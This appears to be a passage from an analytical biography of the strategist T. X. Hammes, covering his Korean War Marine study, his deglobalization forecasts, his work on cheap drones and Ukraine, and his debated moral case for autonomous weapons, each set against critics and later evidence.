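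The Marines at Quantico also had to choose between two ways of calling for aircraft. In the official Army system, a battalion's request passed through regiment, division, corps and army before an air force headquarters assigned the mission, so an urgent call had little chance of an answer within 15 minutes. In the Navy system, a battalion asked an air control unit directly, and higher headquarters stepped in only to object. That was quicker, but a rush of requests could overwhelm the control unit. Marines supporting the Army in the Philippines in 1945 had found a better method, which was to place a pilot with a radio beside the ground commander to talk to the attacking aircraft. The Marines at Quantico wrote this method into their manual.

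In Korea the brigade's pilots and infantry had no common commander below General Douglas MacArthur, so the system relied heavily on the habits and trust that the schools had built. It worked well in the second Naktong battle, from 3 to 5 September. On the first day, observation aircraft found enemy guns and mortars and directed artillery and air strikes that destroyed sixteen positions. Marine night fighters then made six close strikes in the rain. The next day, Company B of the 5th Marines came under heavy fire while crossing a wide stretch of rice paddies. Its commander, Francis Fenton, brought up tanks and called in aircraft, and the company took the high ground beyond without a casualty.

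On 5 September rain and fog grounded the aircraft and knocked out the company radios just as the North Koreans counterattacked. Fenton sent a private, William Wilson, to ask the neighbouring Army unit for artillery. When the Army officer making the request was badly wounded, Wilson took over, directed several fire missions and showed the Army's platoon leaders where to put their men. An Army officer later praised him, calling him "Lieutenant Wilson". Between 300 and 400 North Koreans assaulted Fenton's line before another company arrived with grenades and a working radio. Mortar fire then broke the attack.

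That day is good evidence for Hammes's argument, because the Marines held without the air support that many people credited with their success, and a private did an officer's job. But Army guns supplied much of the fire, and the attackers had already suffered two days of bombing and shelling.

### The book and the problem of comparison

The University Press of Kansas published the revised thesis in September 2010 as *Forgotten Warriors: The 1st Provisional Marine Brigade, the Corps Ethos, and the Korean War*. Some biographies list the same book by its subtitle alone. The thesis had seven chapters, including two that each covered three of the six parts of fighting power. *Forgotten Warriors* (Hammes, 2010) has twelve. Hammes gave each part its own chapter, separated the two Naktong battles, and replaced "Conclusions" with "Why did they win?". He also replaced van Creveld's term in the title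 with "the Corps Ethos".

National Defense University's *Book Release* (2010) presented *Forgotten Warriors* as teaching current forces that culture prepares troops for war as much as technology does. This argument continued Hammes's dispute with the Pentagon over Transformation.

Hammes did not compare the brigade closely enough with the Army to support such a large claim about culture. Van Creveld developed the idea of fighting power by comparing the German and American armies, but Hammes studied only one force, from his own service. Apart from the papers of Uzal Ent, a veteran and historian of the Pusan fighting, the archives he listed hold Marine records. In his concluding chapter, the evidence about the Army is mainly the distance of its command posts, a few officers' recollections, and the story of a tearful sergeant who told a Marine commander that his unit abandoned its dead.

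The Army and the Marines also fought under unequal conditions. The Army battalions that lost in July had gone in one at a time, with no settled line behind them, while the Marines arrived in August as a formed brigade. Estes put the brigade at 90 per cent strength and Eighth Army's units at 50 to 60 per cent. He counted the Marines as one of five "fire brigades" that rushed to threatened sectors, and rejected the official claim that the Marines had saved Eighth Army from panic. Hammes called the brigade badly under-strength, and it did lack a third of its rifle companies, but the Army units around it were apparently even more short of men. A closer study of the Army's fire brigades would have shown whether soldiers could do as well without a background in the Marine Corps.

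Equipment and firepower may also explain part of the difference. Marine squads, platoons and companies had more firepower, according to the U.S. Marine Corps history, and American and South Korean soldiers generally lacked the Marines' close air support, according to ibiblio. Colonel Paul Freeman, whose Army regiment fought beside the brigade, wrote that the Marines' equipment was at least as good as his own and that they used aircraft like artillery. He added that without such support, the Army might as well "disband the Infantry and join the Marines".

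Hammes relied on veterans' accounts to show how culture affected them in battle. Many gave these accounts decades later. He trusted what they said about their feelings but rejected the brigade's stories about its training and fitness. He also took the low number of missing, nine in a month, as a measure of cohesion. But that number also depends on whether a force is advancing and can recover its casualties, or retreating and often cannot.

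The later history of close air support in the war also counts against an explanation based mainly on culture. After the Marines withdrew from North Korea in December 1950, the Air Force took control of their aircraft and concentrated on enemy supply lines. Ground Marines who had been getting air support within minutes now waited hours, sometimes days. They and the pilots had the same training and beliefs as before, but the pilots had a new commander with different priorities. Hammes acknowledged that the brigade's experience would have been very different if MacArthur had put its aircraft under the Air Force from the start.

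## National Defense University, deglobalization and cheap weapons, 2009 to 2026

Hammes joined the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) as a civilian in June 2009 and turned from studying past wars to studying future ones. He became a distinguished research fellow, and INSS still listed him as a distinguished fellow in July 2026. The Atlantic Council in Washington also listed him, in December 2025, as a nonresident senior fellow in its Forward Defense programme.

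Hammes has spoken at events held by two other think tanks, which have profiles of him on their websites. ITIF's *Thomas (TX) Hammes* lists a May 2024 discussion of the American robotics industry, and Defense Priorities' *T. X. Hammes* lists a May 2025 discussion of shipbuilding and competition with China. He has also written for Defense Priorities, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy.

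Hammes usually states in his papers that the views are his own, not those of NDU, the Defense Department or the government. This disclaimer matters in his case because he works for the department whose purchases he criticises.

### Why Hammes expected trade to shrink

In *The Sling and the Stone*, Hammes argued that war changes when society does. In his third book, *Deglobalization and International Security* (2019), he applied that idea to what the economist Klaus Schwab called the fourth industrial revolution, the simultaneous advance of robotics, artificial intelligence, 3D printing, clean energy and other technologies. Earlier industrial revolutions had increased trade, but Hammes expected this one to cause deglobalization, a fall in the share of economic activity that crosses borders, as production moved closer to customers.

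Hammes (2018) explained in *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that companies had moved factories abroad mainly for cheap labour. By 2015 a robot in an electronics factory cost about $4 an hour to run, the same as a Chinese worker, and robots were getting cheaper while Chinese wages rose. Once the wage gap closes, a factory near its customers has the advantage because it spends less on shipping, holds less stock and is less likely to have its designs stolen.

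3D printing adds to this advantage because changing the design of a printed object costs almost nothing, so a local plant can make each item to order. Hammes pointed to a plant owned by the delivery company UPS, where a hundred printers ran day and night with one employee per shift.

He expected services to follow. Software would answer the routine questions that call centres abroad used to handle, and the few hard ones would go to native speakers at home. Energy would become more local too, since a country can sell wind and solar power to its neighbours but cannot ship it across an ocean. In *Will Technological Convergence Reverse Globalization?*, Hammes (2016) had already given indoor farms as another example, because they grow fresh food in the cities where people eat it.

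Hammes argued that Americans who trade less with the rest of the world have less reason to pay for its stability. Automation would also destroy jobs (he cited an estimate of 38 per cent of American jobs within fifteen years), and federal debt would force a choice between spending at home and spending abroad. Cheap weapons would make every intervention bloodier and more expensive. Hammes thought the United States would do well because of its large market, its own energy and its lead in innovation, but that countries relying on American protection had more to worry about.

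Reviewers liked the economic half of Hammes's *Deglobalization and International Security* better than the military half. In *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Mark Peters, a retired Air Force officer, called the discussion of technology exceptional but thought the military part fell slightly short and that Hammes had not tied his material together.

Sarah Tenney, a political scientist at The Citadel, a military college, made a more specific complaint in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Deglobalization and International Security*. She argued that the book's first half predicts mass unemployment and growing inequality, which suggests riots, civil wars and terrorism, yet the second half is mostly about war between great powers. She also asked how Russia and Iran could remain serious threats if the world oil market was about to collapse. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakens her case that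 Hammes worried too much about wars between states. But her objection about oil still holds, because one half of the book treats Russia as a serious threat while the other predicts an oil collapse that would bankrupt it.

### What trade has done since

Hammes thought deglobalization had already begun. World Bank figures showed goods trade stalling as a share of world output after 2011, and its value falling from $18.995 trillion to $16.482 trillion in 2015. The fall in value is weak evidence of deglobalization because oil prices had collapsed and the dollar had risen, so the same cargo was worth fewer dollars. The volume of goods traded grew that year.

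Later figures count against his argument. Trade reached a record 63 per cent of world output in 2022, according to Our World in Data (2024). High energy prices inflated that figure, as low ones had depressed the figure for 2015, so trade volumes are a better test. The World Trade Organization's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) estimates that the volume of trade in goods and services grew about 4.7 per cent in 2025, while the world economy grew 2.9 per cent. Production did not leave Asia either. The region accounted for 71 per cent of the growth in goods trade, and China's exports rose 9.2 per cent.

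Artificial intelligence has so far increased trade, not reduced it as Hammes expected. Data centres need chips and servers, which only a few countries make. Such goods accounted for 47 per cent of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2026, according to Associated Press' *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026), and trade in them rose 67 per cent in a year. The WTO doubled its forecast for goods trade growth in 2026 despite a war in the Middle East that disrupted shipments of oil and fertiliser.

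Hammes's forecast could still come true. He wrote in 2016 of "the next decade or two", and a boom in building data centres is weak evidence of where companies will put their factories once the machines in those centres can run them. He was also right that voters in America and Europe were turning against trade and that large new trade agreements had poor prospects. The WTO estimates that only 72 per cent of world trade now takes place on its standard terms, under which a country charges all members the same tariff. But exporters that lost sales in North America found buyers in South America and Africa. World trade has not fallen, so if Americans are losing interest in the stability of the world, falling trade cannot be the reason.

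### Small, smart and cheap

The other half of the book grew out of *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016), a paper Hammes wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In the paper, he still disagreed with Pentagon planners, but he now expected technology to favour their opponents.

Hammes began with battleships, on which navies spent most of their money between the world wars. The largest grew from 27,000 tons to more than 71,000 and the range of their guns doubled, but they still did the same job. Aircraft received much less money but improved much faster, partly because civilian manufacturers were competing to build them. By mid-1942 they had made the battleship almost irrelevant. Hammes suspected that America's small number of excellent but very expensive ships and aircraft were becoming irrelevant too. The comparison is less tidy than he made it, because the cheap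 aircraft that sank battleships flew from carriers, which were among the most expensive ships afloat.

Researchers could buy an underwater glider, a small drone that can cross an ocean without refuelling, for about $100,000. Hammes calculated that a country could buy 17,500 of them for the price of one Virginia-class nuclear submarine, or nearly 30,000 if 3D printing cut the gliders' cost by 40 per cent. The country could turn them into mines that travel to an enemy's harbour by themselves.

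The sum compares prices but not abilities. These gliders carried instruments rather than warheads, and Hammes knew that somebody would have to develop them into weapons. They also move more slowly than a person walks, so they could block a strait but not chase a fleet. His better point was that a country without the skill to run a submarine force could manage gliders, and that a few mines can hurt a trading nation just by raising insurance costs.

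He also argued that small drones can do serious damage even though they carry little explosive. Against a parked aircraft or a fuel depot, a drone needs to carry only a detonator, because the target already contains material that will burn or explode. He warned that an enemy could attack aircraft on the ground instead of fighting them in the air. Ukraine did this on 1 June 2025, when it launched 117 drones from lorries near Russian bomber bases.

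Hammes drew four conclusions for the United States. Enemies would be able to strike its bases and even its home ports. Numbers would matter again, after decades in which American forces had relied on precision to beat larger armies. Flexible factories would allow industry to mobilise for war, as it did in the 1940s. Defence would become stronger than attack, perhaps as dominant as it was in the trenches of the First World War.

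In one example, Hammes imagined Islamic State proving to Kuwait that it could hit an airliner at the country's airport, then promising not to if Kuwait closed its airfields to the states fighting in Iraq. The group would never have to face an American soldier. This is a form of the fourth-generation warfare he described in his first book, using a better weapon to attack a government's will to continue.

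### The test of Ukraine

In *Game-changers*, an Atlantic Council report, Hammes (2023) examined the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and found three changes that together favoured the defender. Ukrainian programmers had joined civilian phones, satellites and drones into one system for finding targets and sending their locations to the guns. Commercial satellites and drones watched the battlefield almost continuously. Accurate weapons had become cheap enough to use in large numbers.

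An American M1A2 tank costs at least $9 million. Hammes estimated that a country could buy dozens of loitering munitions for that price. These are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then destroy themselves in striking it, and the ones he had in mind cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. His estimate holds at the lower end of that range, since $9 million buys 45 at $200,000 each, but it buys only 18 at $500,000.

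Hammes used geometry to dispute the argument that infantry walking ahead of the tanks could have protected them. To keep enemies armed with a missile that has a range of 800 metres away from a tank, infantry must hold a perimeter about 5,000 metres long. Against the American Javelin, which has a range of 4,000 metres, the perimeter grows to about 25,000 metres. In practice infantry would guard only the likely approaches, so the calculation overstates the task, but it shows how quickly the task grows with the missile's range.

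According to Hammes, defenders have an advantage because they can keep still, while attackers have to move and so reveal themselves. A defender can hide, choose when to fire and then move to a position prepared beforehand. Long-range weapons also let defenders aim at the same place while staying far apart.

The same report contains much of the evidence for a more cautious view. At the start of the war, more than 90 per cent of each side's equipment was of twentieth-century design. Artillery had fired about two million rounds. Small helicopter-type drones survived only three missions on average, and observers attributed most Ukrainian drone losses to Russian jamming. Stacie Pettyjohn, whose findings appear in *Swarms over the Strait* (Center for a New American Security, 2024), concluded that drones had so far changed warfare by evolution rather than revolution. Hammes saw the small share of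 modern equipment in each army as a sign of what was coming, like the German assault troops and British tanks of 1918, but one year of war could not settle whether he or Pettyjohn was right.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies challenges Hammes on the defender's advantage. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather troops in one place, but he argues that drone swarms can make attacks effective again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. He works through cases in Kaliningrad, the Baltic states and the South China Sea. It is hard for Hammes to rule this out, because in his own example from 1918 new weapons ended a long period of defensive strength. Ukraine's raid on the bomber bases was also an attack, though a raid does not have to hold ground. Jensen's case depends on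 whether swarms can blind a defender long enough for troops to advance and stay.

High-power microwaves, which disable electronics, could undermine Hammes's other claim, that many cheap weapons will beat a few expensive ones. CNAS (2025) judged microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. Hammes had expected such weapons to help defenders, who can draw power from the national grid while attackers must carry their own. But if microwaves work from a ship or an air base, they may also protect some of the expensive equipment he wanted to stop buying.

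Ukraine also obtained its cheap drones through world trade, which fits badly with the first half of Hammes's 2019 book. He had expected such weapons to accompany a decline in trade, and had calculated that a plant with a hundred 3D printers could make 10,000 drone bodies a day. Most of Ukraine's drones in the first year were commercial products that volunteers bought on the open market and adapted. Many of the drones and parts came from China.

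Elbit Systems of America, Maxar Technologies and SAIC paid for the 2023 report. Elbit's parent company makes loitering munitions, and Maxar sells satellite images, which Hammes praised by name. A Maxar director also commented on the draft. The companies stood to gain from Hammes's views, though he had held them since at least 2016 and the Atlantic Council states that its donors do not determine its conclusions.

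### Missiles on merchant ships

Hammes has argued that the United States could avoid the cost of many current weapons systems by choosing missiles and drones that work equally well from land, sea or air, because their launchers can then be cheap. In early 2025 he applied this idea to the Navy in two articles, *Build Containerized Missile Ships for Rapid and Affordable Fleet Growth* and *Warship Weapons for Merchant Ship Platforms*. As the titles indicate, he wanted to enlarge the fleet quickly by putting containerized missiles on merchant ships. He returned to the limits of spending that November in *We Can't Buy Our Way Out*, for the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank.

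His own earlier warnings raise doubts about the proposal. In 2016 he wrote that warships' speed and defences would make them difficult targets for drones, and that cargo ships would be much more vulnerable, mainly because they have to stop and unload. A missile ship would not have to do that, but it would still be slow. The idea makes sense only if such ships are cheap enough to lose, and losing one would also put its crew at risk.

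### The moral case for autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, published by the Atlantic Council in November 2023, Hammes argued that democracies have a moral duty to build autonomous weapons and, if necessary, to use them. Once a person has activated such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Hammes denied that autonomous weapons are new. In 1979 the United States fielded the Captor mine, which sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when its sensors detected a suitable submarine. More than ten countries operate the Israeli Harpy, a drone that flies to an area and hunts for targets by their electronic signals. Even an ordinary landmine kills without anyone choosing the victim.

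Seven months earlier he had written that fully autonomous weapons "simply do not and cannot exist", because people always design them and set their rules. He had since changed his mind about the word "autonomous", but his view of the machines was the same.

The precedents support Hammes less than he thought. Captor targets submarines and Harpy targets air-defence radars, not people. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest by target, place and time. Those rules would allow many of the weapons on Hammes's list. The exception is the landmine, which kills people indiscriminately and which most countries have banned for that reason. Hammes replied that a smart mine is at least designed to tell soldiers from civilians. He also doubted that such bans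 last, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty out of fear of Russia.

Hammes drew his practical argument for autonomous drones from Ukraine, which had ordered 200,000 drones for 2023 and trained 10,000 pilots. Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so each side has a reason to build drones that need no link. Autonomy also makes it possible to fly thousands of drones at once, because each no longer needs its own pilot. The Cipher Brief cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine has begun to use swarms guided by artificial intelligence. Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. This keeps a person in control, but it doesn't solve the shortage of pilots.

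Opponents of autonomous weapons worry most about responsibility. The Red Cross asked who would explain an autonomous weapon's attack on civilians, and Hammes answered that the operator who activated the weapon and the commander who gave the order would, as they do now. His answer works well when someone launches a weapon carelessly, but less well when a machine does something neither the operator nor the commander could have foreseen, because a court would struggle to convict either.

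Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law at Notre Dame, argues that a person must make the decision to kill close to the time of the killing. The operator Hammes describes may have made it hours or days earlier, without knowing who would be there. His comparison with existing weapons does not answer her objection, because a soldier firing a rifle can see whether the target has raised his hands.

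Hammes also rejected the claim that death by machine offends human dignity. Human soldiers kill out of anger, exhaustion and prejudice, and he could not see why their victims die with more dignity. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), dispute the idea that removing emotion makes killing more humane. They point out that some of the worst killing in history was calm and systematic, and argue that autonomous weapons encourage their users to see people as objects to process. This is a stronger objection than the one Hammes answered, because it concerns how the weapons affect their users. It also counts against his argument from numbers, because Renic and Schwarz fear the ability to attack thousands of targets at once.

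His final argument is that a government does its citizens a grave wrong if it sends them to war without the weapons to win. He limited this to large conventional wars. When American drones hunted individual terrorists, analysts and lawyers had days to consider each strike, and Hammes thought it right to refuse autonomous weapons then and in similar cases in future. His argument depends on autonomous weapons bringing victory or saving lives overall. His own work gives reason to doubt this. He had warned in 2016 that cheap autonomous drones would soon reach small states, insurgents and terrorists, so an army that gains such weapons will also have to face them.

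American policy permits such weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023 and still in force in early 2026, requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force and a senior review before development and again before use. Hammes welcomed the permission but thought the reviews would be too slow.

He expected any treaty on autonomous weapons to fail, as the medieval ban on crossbows had. A better precedent is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which governments agreed to before any army had used such lasers widely. That ban was made under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement under which governments have been discussing autonomous weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the convention's expert group had until that year to propose the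 elements of an agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block any proposal.
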